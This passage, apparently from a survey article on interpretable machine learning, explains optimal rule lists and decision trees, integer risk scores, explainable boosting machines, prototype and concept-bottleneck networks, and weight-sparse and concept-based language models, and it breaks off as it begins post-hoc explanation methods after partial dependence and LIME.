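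Rudin and colleagues report that on the Monk 2 benchmark, CART produced a 16-leaf decision tree with 69% test accuracy. A newer algorithm, GOSDT, found a nine-leaf tree with 73% accuracy. An analyst who saw only the CART tree could not tell whether decision trees were a bad choice for this problem or CART had failed to find a good one.

GOSDT and its relatives start from an explicit objective, and lower scores are better:

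score(f) = share of training examples f gets wrong + λ × size(f).

A model's score is its error plus λ times its size, where size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree, and a lower score is better. With λ = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 28% error scores 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32. A tree with seven leaves and 26% error scores 0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33, which is worse because the three extra leaves add 0.03 to the penalty but reduce error by only 0.02. With λ = 0.005, the larger tree is better, with a score of 0.295 compared with 0.30.

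Finding the tree with the lowest score is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on every data set. Trying all the candidates is impractical even for rule lists, because 100 candidate rules can form about nine billion ordered lists of five. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that skips most of these lists by a method called branch and bound.

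CORELS builds lists from the top down, one rule at a time. Suppose it is predicting re-arrest with λ = 0.01, and the best complete list so far scores 0.36. It then evaluates a partial list of two rules, which together classify 80% of defendants and get 35% of all defendants wrong. Any longer list that begins with these two rules makes the same mistakes, because later rules apply only to the remaining defendants. Even if the later rules made no mistakes, the score could not fall below 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. CORELS can therefore discard the partial list and all its extensions, perhaps millions of lists, without evaluating those extensions.

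The objective allows further shortcuts. A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can't reduce the error by as much as its penalty of 0.01, so with 2,000 training examples every rule must decide at least 20. If several orderings of the same rules cover the same people, CORELS keeps only the most accurate one. It also counts the mistakes that no model can avoid, such as misclassifying one of the two loans with identical columns but different outcomes. The search ends when CORELS has examined or ruled out every list.

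For re-arrest within two years in Broward County, Florida, the result was this:

- if the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict re-arrest;
- otherwise, if the defendant is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest;
- otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest;
- otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

A reader can immediately see that the list oddly predicts re-arrest for a woman of 22 with three prior offences but not for a woman of 20 with the same record. Having the lowest score available does not make every rule in the list sensible, and a court might prefer a slightly less accurate list without this quirk.

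According to Angelino and colleagues, CORELS usually finds the best rule list within seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that no list is better. This proof, or certificate, partly answers the objection, raised against Rudin's proposed ban, that a failed search proves nothing. The proof covers only lists made from the chosen candidate rules and scored on the training data. A good additive model might still exist, and a different list might do best on new cases.

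*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to trees, which are much more numerous than lists. Asking about age and then about prior offences can lead to the same group of people as asking in the opposite order, so the paper's algorithm, GOSDT, identifies each subproblem by the training examples that reach it and solves it only once. GOSDT can also optimise other measures, including AUC. If the user stops it early, it reports how far the current tree could be from the best one, which CART cannot do.

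These algorithms need yes-or-no features, so a column such as income has to become a set of tests like "income above 31,500". If all 2,000 borrowers have different incomes, there are 1,999 places to put the threshold, and the search can grow exponentially with the number of tests. Some algorithms save time by never placing a threshold between two neighbouring examples with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this lowered the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT considers every threshold. It can handle tens of thousands of examples but works best with a small or medium number of features.

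A later version of GOSDT narrows the search with guesses from an opaque model. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), the guesses came from a boosted ensemble, and GOSDT reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial competitor on re-arrest and credit data. A wrong guess can remove the best tree from the search, so the user gives up part of the guarantee of finding it. Rudin and colleagues report that the algorithm found a seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds on a FICO credit data set with 23 features.

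### Points that convert to a risk

Doctors and criminologists have designed points scores by hand since at least the 1920s. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients to whole numbers automates the work, but rounding can remove many small coefficients that together may matter a great deal. For example, if the coefficients are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and a long tail of smaller ones, rounding leaves 5, 6 and zeros for the rest.

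The alternative is to require whole numbers from the start. For a score that adds up points bⱼ for features xⱼ, Rudin sets the problem of minimising

(1/n) × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × scoreᵢ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ),

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened to person i and −1 if it did not, and every bⱼ is a whole number from −10 to 10. The first term is the logistic loss. With ten features there are 21¹⁰ ways to assign the points, or about 17 trillion.

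RiskSLIM, the algorithm in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), searches this space with cutting planes. The loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the points, which is difficult for software that handles whole numbers. RiskSLIM approximates the loss with a few flat planes that touch it from below, then finds the whole-number points that minimize this approximation. If the true loss at those points is higher than the approximation, it adds another plane there and solves again. The minimum of the approximation is never above the true minimum, and the loss of the best score found so far is never below it, so that score is optimal when the two values are equal.

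Rudin's example predicts re-arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a higher number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and it takes one point away from people aged 40 or over. The total converts to a risk by the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − score)).

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
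|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of re-arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance, has two points and a 73.1% risk of re-arrest. A 45-year-old with the same record has zero points and a 26.9% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The drawback of this simplicity is that the table can contain only six risks and the formula fixes the distance between them. A reviewer should therefore check on new data that about 73% of people with two points are re-arrested.

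One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him finish a score. Hospitals use another RiskSLIM score, 2HELPS2B, to guide the treatment of critically ill patients. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues wrote that RiskSLIM could in practice handle thousands of examples and tens of features within an hour. They considered that slow for an expert who wants to adjust the requirements and run it again.

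*FasterRisk* (2022) presents a method that takes minutes. It first finds a model with few features and unrounded coefficients, then collects a varied pool of other models that perform about as well. Before rounding, it multiplies the coefficients by a common factor. For example, coefficients of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3 would round to 1, 0 and 0, but multiplying them by ten gives 9, 4 and −3. The conversion table then divides the total by ten. The user gets a collection of scores to choose from. Because the method relies on approximations, it does not prove, as RiskSLIM does, that no better score exists.

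### One curve per feature

Rule lists and points scores break a feature like income into a few steps. Additive models can follow its whole course, which makes them popular for medical records with many continuous measurements. The general form, with terms for pairs of features, is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where g is the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome, each fⱼ is the shape function of one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for two features.

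Statisticians traditionally fitted smooth curves, but the explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves by boosting, with each small tree limited to one feature. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the software package in which Microsoft researchers first released the EBM. For the loan data, the EBM fits a tree to the current errors using income alone and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It does the same with debts, late payments and years in the job, recalculating the errors before each tree, and then returns to income. The EBM repeats this procedure on different subsamples and averages the curves, so that they depend less on which loans were in the data.

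An explainable boosting machine (EBM) trains on one feature at a time, in rotation. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) explains that the steps are small so that the order of the features hardly matters. The rotation also affects how the model divides weight between correlated features. If income and years in the job carry much the same information, a procedure that always chose the most useful feature might give nearly all the weight to one of them, whereas the EBM splits it between the two.

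Training takes longer than fitting a simple regression, but not prohibitively long. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, measured average training times of 22 seconds for a small heart disease data set, four minutes for census income data and nearly eight minutes for card fraud data. Better settings cut the census time to 26 seconds with no loss of AUC.

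Curves alone miss interactions, such as when heavy debts are dangerous only for people new to their jobs. A model with 23 features has 253 possible pairs, so the usual method fits the curves first, ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and adds the best few. Charran R and Das Mahapatra (2023) warn in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that EBMs can pick spurious pairs involving redundant features, or let one feature appear in all the pairs.

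Even well-chosen pair terms make a model harder to read. On a data set of bicycle rentals, one model with pair terms needed a curve and seven coloured surfaces to show the effect of the hour. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving a feature several curves instead, each for a different situation. The hour gets one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. On these data, the method closed 83% of the gap in error between a model with one curve per feature and one with pair terms.

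Across 24 data sets, these models never did worse than plain additive models, and they matched or beat EBMs with pair terms on more than half. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from the multiple curves than from the surfaces. However, a prediction can jump when a case crosses from one situation to another. Because an opaque model finds the situations during training, the method also misses any interaction that the opaque model missed.

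*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds each curve from a few threshold rules. Its model of liver disease includes the rule that bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL raises the risk of the most advanced stage. In the data, 58% of patients who met this threshold had reached that stage, compared with 35% of all patients. On six data sets, FlagGAM's AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of an EBM without pair terms, but it lost the least AUC of the models compared when the researchers removed or distorted some of the inputs. A missing value triggers no rule, which is useful in a hospital where half the tests may not have been done.

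### Reading and editing a curve

Readers of a shape function can look for places where it contradicts what experts know. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Its curve showed a sudden drop in risk at 332, for which there is no medical reason. Doctors usually do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and the dataset used the average, 332, for missing values. The model had therefore learned to associate 332 with patients whose doctors saw no need for the test.

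The prediction is correct for this data set but would fail in a hospital that tests everyone. An analyst can correct the data and retrain the model, or edit the curve directly with a tool such as GAM Changer. The effect of an edit is easy to calculate. If the lender raises the income curve by 0.2 between 30,000 and 35,000, the applicant with an income of 32,000 goes from log-odds of −1.1 to −0.9, and the estimated risk of default rises from 25% to 29%. Applicants outside this range are unaffected. An edited model needs a new test, because the other curves were fitted alongside the old one and may still compensate for the feature that was changed.

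An analyst can also build a requirement into the training. For example, a lender can guarantee that another late payment never lowers the estimated risk by allowing only upward steps in the curve that relates late payments to risk.

### Choosing from every good tree

Rudin and colleagues recommend computing the whole Rashomon set to handle requirements that experts think of only after seeing a model. TreeFARMS, the algorithm in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), does this for small trees. It uses the same kind of bounds as GOSDT but discards fewer partial trees. If the best tree scores 0.30 and the user accepts a margin of 0.01, TreeFARMS rejects a partial tree only when no extension of it could score 0.31 or less. A tree consists of a first test with a smaller tree on each side, so the algorithm can build the full set by combining good smaller trees it has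 already found.

An alternative is to train trees on many random samples of the data. In the paper's comparisons, this produced many duplicates, and most of the trees scored too badly to belong to the Rashomon set. TreeFARMS was the only method guaranteed to find every member. Listing the whole set takes much more computation than finding the best tree, though Rudin and colleagues say it can be done in minutes for most problems of reasonable size. Similar algorithms exist for points scores and additive models, and some sample from the set when it is too large to list.

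A user can then check each tree in the list. A court could discard every tree in which an additional prior offence changes the prediction from re-arrest to no re-arrest, then pick the remaining tree with the smallest difference in false alarm rates between black and white defendants. An interactive display called TimberTrek lets people browse such a set, such as the 1,365 best small trees for the Broward County data. If no tree in the list meets the requirement, any tree of this kind that does meet it must be less accurate than the margin allows.

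Picking the best of 1,365 trees risks a chance result, just as the student's repeated experiments did, so the court should measure the chosen tree's false alarm rates again on defendants whose data were not used to choose it.

It is also uncertain how much users gain from being able to choose a model. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) prepared 92 EBMs that predicted bicycle rentals about equally well but differed in their features, pair terms and level of detail. They split 108 people into two groups, and for one group an algorithm adapted the model to each person over several rounds. People in this group ended up with quite different models, but they did not draw significantly better conclusions from them than the control group did, or find them significantly easier to understand.

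### When equally accurate curves disagree

The more serious difficulty is that accurate models can show contradictory patterns in the same data. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the Broward County re-arrest data, and three of them were similarly accurate. One showed no effect of race on re-arrest, while another, made of smooth curves, showed a strong effect. In the smooth-curve model, risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, but length of stay had no effect in the third model.

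Each curve accurately describes its own model, but reading it as a fact about defendants would be a mistake. Race, age and criminal history are correlated, and a training procedure can assign their shared influence to any of them without losing much accuracy. An investigator who saw only the model with the flat race curve might wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

That model was a variant of the EBM that always refines the contribution of the most useful feature instead of cycling through the features, so it relies on fewer of them. Chang and colleagues argue that such sparse models can hide bias and perform badly for small groups. On the re-arrest data, the variant's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse model did better for the 11 Native American defendants.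 On the census income data, which give firmer evidence, the sparse model's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "other".

Supporters of interpretable models disagree about sparsity. Rudin values it because people can check a short model and calculate it without mistakes. Chang and colleagues instead recommend additive models built from trees, including the EBM, for their balance of accuracy and fidelity to patterns in the data. One of them, Rich Caruana, helped develop the EBM, but their tests on simulated data, where the true patterns are known, also support the recommendation. The two positions suit different tasks. A judge who has to apply a score by hand needs a short one, while an auditor looking for bias in the data should use a model that includes every feature, and preferably several such models.

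Bias can also stay hidden when developers try to make a model fairer. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM for the census data to reduce the gap between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.928. The curve for sex became flatter, but this does not show that the model treats men and women more alike, because it may now rely more on occupation and other features correlated with sex. An auditor would have to compare the predictions for the two groups directly.

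## Neural networks built to show their reasoning

Rule lists, points scores and additive models depend on input columns that are meaningful individually, such as a borrower's debts. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and no single one is evidence that the picture shows a sparrow. A single word is often not much more informative, since its meaning depends on the words around it. Researchers who want interpretable models of images and text therefore usually keep a neural network to process the raw input, and then make it pass its results through a stage that people can read.

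### Comparing parts of a picture with known cases

Birdwatchers and radiologists often justify a judgement by pointing to part of a picture and comparing it with a case they know. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built this kind of comparison into a network called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 bird species.

An ordinary image network first divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell by a list of a few hundred numbers. ProtoPNet compares these lists with stored ones called prototypes, ten for each species. Every prototype is the list for a patch of a real training photograph, such as the head of one particular woodpecker, so people can look at it. The score for a match is

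similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when they are identical. A squared distance of 0.5 gives a score of about 1.1, and a distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. ProtoPNet takes the best match for each prototype anywhere in the picture, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results for each species. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a head prototype and the wing 4.4 against a wing prototype. The last stage is thus a points score, like the lender's, with resemblances in place of late payments.

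Training has three steps and does not require anyone to label parts such as heads or wings. The first step adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. The third tunes the weights and shrinks towards zero those that would let the network identify a species by elimination, for example because the bird does not look like a gull.

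Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard image networks and compared each with the unconstrained version, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Underlying network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

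Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The best network with prototypes was about two points less accurate than the best without them. Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best rival systems on cropped pictures. But the combined model has up to 6,000 prototypes to inspect instead of 2,000, and combining three ordinary networks would probably have raised their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, a combined ProtoPNet reached 80.8%, against 86.5% for the best system in the comparison.

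### When similar patches do not look similar

People can inspect the prototypes and the sum, but the network that turns the picture into lists of numbers is still opaque, and it determines which patches count as close. Training rewards any closeness that helps identify the species, whether or not people would see a resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that adding specially designed noise to photographs, or just compressing them as JPEG files, could make ProtoPNet explain its decisions with matches that made no sense to a person.

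Two patches that both show a bird's head might match because of the beak, the colour or the leaves behind the head. Chen and colleagues found that the patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same part of the bird, and that they could automatically remove prototypes without a clear species, which were usually background. That is reassuring about ordinary photographs, but it does not show which property of the head the network used.

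Researchers have since proposed several repairs to *This Looks Like That*. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method that explains the prototypes after ProtoPNet has learned them, which brings back the post-hoc explanation that the design was meant to avoid. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) changes the network itself so that it illustrates each prototype with several patches. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, a viewer can infer that colour is what matters. Ma and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the original prototype networks. The extra patches make it easier to guess what a prototype represents, but the network still learns its own standard of closeness, so Hoffmann's objection also applies to it.

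### Putting named concepts in the middle

Koh and colleagues proposed a different readable stage in 2020. Their concept bottleneck model first scores the input on concepts that people have chosen and named, then predicts the label from those scores alone:

input → concept scores → label.

In the simplest version, the second arrow is a weighted sum. Each training example needs the right answer for every concept and for the label, and training penalises errors in both.

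Suppose a network grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee (the numbers are invented) by the formula

grade = 0.5 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 1.5 × (narrowed joint).

The network scores one X-ray 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint, which gives a grade of 2.6. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a shadow and changes the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The radiologist can make this correction without knowing how the network calculated the original score.

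Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied a concept bottleneck model for film music. It turns ten seconds of audio into seven scores, including melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and computes eight emotion ratings as weighted sums of those scores. They compared it with a network of the same shape whose seven middle numbers had no assigned meanings. They then made very small changes to the audio, chosen to increase the errors as much as possible. The model with named concepts withstood these changes much better than the opaque networks, and about as well as networks trained specifically to resist them.

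The interpretable model also learned from musicians' ratings of 5,000 snippets, while the opaque models had only 360 soundtrack excerpts. The extra data may explain part of the difference, and the test set held only about 36 excerpts, so the comparison does not establish that meaningful concepts keep a network from relying on irrelevant details.

### What concept scores can hide

Two concepts cannot capture everything in an X-ray that bears on arthritis, so training that rewards accurate grades tends to put other useful information into the concept scores. For example, the network might give 0.91 for bone spurs to younger patients and 0.97 to older ones. Both scores mean "yes" to a radiologist, but the final formula can use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. The formula still correctly predicts how changing a score will affect the grade, but the concept's name no longer describes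 everything the score contains. Correcting a score may then have unintended effects, because changing 0.97 to 1 also erases the hidden information about age.

An analyst can measure leakage by predicting the label twice, once from the network's scores and once from the true answers for each concept. If 80% of knees can be graded correctly from the true answers and 88% from the scores, the extra eight points must come from information the concept names do not cover. The analyst can also train a separate model to guess a patient's age from the scores, and check whether it is more accurate than a model that uses the true answers.

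To fix this, Koh and colleagues trained the two stages separately. The second stage learns from the true concept answers, so errors in the label cannot distort the scores. However, the model loses any useful information that its concepts leave out. Later designs add a channel for unnamed information and penalise it for repeating what the named concepts contain. This keeps the accuracy, but part of every prediction then comes from unnamed information.

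### What would it mean to read a language model?

Rudin considers language the hardest case because nobody has yet defined interpretability for large language models. In Gulan's interview *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin compares these models to a smoothie, in which nobody can tell where any ingredient went.

Interpretable models are easier to build for classifying text than for generating it. Ximing Wen, a doctoral student at Drexel University, has built text classifiers that justify a decision by showing similar examples from their training data. She says in AIhub's *Making AI systems more transparent and trustworthy* (2026) that they match opaque models in accuracy, but that extending the approach to models that generate text is still a major open problem. A bird classifier picks one of 200 possible answers to a single question, while a language model has to handle any question and builds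 its answer by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

Without an agreed definition, researchers have picked their own. A group at OpenAI tried to make a language model's internal connections simple enough to trace. A group at Guide Labs tried to attach named concepts to every token a model produces. *From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper, supports the second approach and argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design decision, like the choice of vocabulary.

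### Removing almost all the connections

Each neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to take part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of these connections. After every training step they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, keeping fewer and fewer until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

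They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used a pruning procedure to search for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. When sparse and ordinary models had equal overall performance, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

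The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention unit, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching closing mark.

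The circuit for nested lists provided a stronger test because it led to a prediction. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. The full model made this mistake, not just the circuit, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

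Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they worked out by hand took about a day. Even in these small models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the size limit and the computation needed for training as problems.

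*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead allows only a few neurons in certain layers to be active at once. Most of the neurons had a single recognisable meaning. The restriction reduced performance, but a moderately wider network could make up for the loss.

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to replace the most capable ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the project, describes having to train new models as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The researchers mainly hope to learn what to look for in ordinary networks. Rudin, by contrast, wants organisations to use the interpretable model itself.

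### Small circuits can mislead

A circuit can perform a task without being the one the model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following male names with "is" and female names with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing "he" or "she" correctly.

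Another task was to complete sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her" or "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits nearly always failed on those sentences, and someone who read one would have wrongly expected the same of the full model.

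The replication's criticism applies to the pruning procedure, not to sparse training. Its experiments mostly set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average value, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues' result on brackets is more reliable because they tested their prediction on the whole model.

### Code written by a language model

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task in advance. They delete one weight, record where the model's predictions change, and show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. They then test each function by restoring the weight only where the function applies. For a function to count as good, this must undo at least 75% of the damage,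 and restoring the weight everywhere else must undo at most 25%.

On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed this test, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but about five in six of the non-zero weights in the better sparse model still have no short description that works.

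These functions could not replace the network, because they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. A language model could instead write a complete rule list, for example one that sorts complaints by urgency, and a company could then use the rules alone. The rule list would be an interpretable model in Rudin's sense, even though the language model is opaque, because staff could read every rule and measure its accuracy on test data. However, rules about individual words would miss much of what makes a complaint urgent, and if the rules used a neural network to detect anger, that part would be opaque again.

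### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. To build a list of concepts broad enough for general text, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

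At each position in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, h, and converts it into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B splits the list into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The conversion is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts, and the first two split further into individual concepts. The parts would add up to the score even if the concepts did nothing, because the remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly drop the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

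In the finished model, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the token scores. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which greatly outnumber the named ones. Up to 128 unnamed concepts and 32 named ones can contribute to a prediction, so the named concepts may account for much less than 87.6%.

The team also asked people whether the concepts made sense. Annotators who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and none in 17%. In blind ratings of 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names by other annotators. These results support the list of concepts, but they do not show that Steerling-8B uses each concept as its name suggests. The evidence for that is weaker. A language model rated how well the tokens that each concept favours fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

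To limit leakage, training began with the true concept labels in place of the model's own scores, much as Koh and colleagues recommend, but phased the labels out completely by the end. A penalty discouraged overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but it detects only linear overlap. It could therefore miss a "sports" score that also contains information about gender, an example Madsen and colleagues use to explain leakage.

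Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used two to 16 times as much computation. Because of this difference in computation, the comparison cannot isolate the concepts' effect on performance. In a better test, its developers trained smaller models with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concepts made performance slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B is poor at programming, solving 8.5% and 11% of the problems on two standard tests, which its developers attribute partly to a lack of code in the training data.

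Correcting a concept also works less well than in the X-ray example. When the team tried to strengthen chosen concepts after the main phase of training, it never worked for about a third of them. On average across all 72 concepts, strengthening still put more of the concept into the text than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text's quality was only 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 2, against 1.59 with the prompt. Further training raised the quality only to 1.06.

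Madsen and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable, meaning that people can use it to answer certain questions about its outputs, such as which concepts raised a word's score. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader can learn that the concept of state elections made "ballot" more likely, but not how the layers below identified state elections as the passage's topic.

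## The case for explaining opaque models after training

Building prototypes or named concepts into a network means training a new model, which may be less accurate. An organisation that already has an accurate opaque model can instead keep it and explain its predictions afterwards, much as Breiman advised in 2001.

The best argument for doing so is the cost of giving up accuracy. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong in 2% of cases but gives no reasons, and a doctor who is wrong in 15% but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate before trusting the tool. But a hospital that turned it down would misdiagnose 150 patients in every 1,000 instead of 20. If nobody can build an interpretable model that does as well, patients may be better off with the tool and an imperfect explanation of it. (Ramachandram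 and colleagues themselves recommend interpretable models wherever they perform well enough.)

Many explanation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an organisation can keep using them when it replaces its model. Developers can use them to look for faults, lenders to give rejected applicants reasons, and regulators to compare a random forest with a neural network in the same terms.

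### Partial dependence

The lender's 300-tree ensemble has no debt curve to read, but an analyst can compute one. The analyst sets debts to 20% of income in all 2,000 loan records, leaves the other columns alone, runs the ensemble on the altered records and averages its predictions. Doing the same at 25%, 30% and so on gives the partial dependence curve, whose height at a debt level v is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of borrower i).

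The curve shows exactly how the average prediction changes with debts if debts are unrelated to the other features, but if they are related, the average includes predictions for cases that hardly exist. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. The average for a height of two metres may include people who weigh less than 50 kg, and the model's predictions for such people mean little. A variant called accumulated local effects (ALE) largely avoids this problem by measuring how predictions change over short ranges of a feature's values, using only the cases that fall within each range.

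An average can also hide opposite effects. If more debt raises the predicted risk for half the borrowers and lowers it for the other half, the curve may be flat even though debt affects every borrower's prediction. Drawing one curve per borrower reveals this, but the analyst must read 2,000 curves.

### LIME

A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, not the average. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) for this purpose. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the opaque model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count for more. It minimises

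Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f is the opaque model, g is a linear model with a limited number of features, z runs over the altered copies, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

The textbook chapter *LIME* applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives a 99% probability of spam to a comment inviting people to the writer's channel for a Christmas song. LIME deletes words at random and runs the filter again. In the examples shown, the probability stays at 99% as long as the word "channel" remains and drops to 17% when it is deleted, so LIME's linear model gives that word all the weight. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. For tabular data, it draws new random values for each column.

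Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault that test accuracy had hidden. Their classifier, trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was right on 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the test posts (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%), so a developer who compared only test scores would have chosen the worse classifier.

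LIME's weak point is that its explanations depend on how wide a neighbourhood it uses around the case. For tabular data, its standard software sets this width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 1.5 for the four columns of the loan data. According to *LIME*, there is no good way to choose the width, and changing it can turn a positive effect into a negative one. Running LIME twice on the same case can also give different explanations, because the altered copies are random.

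### SHAP

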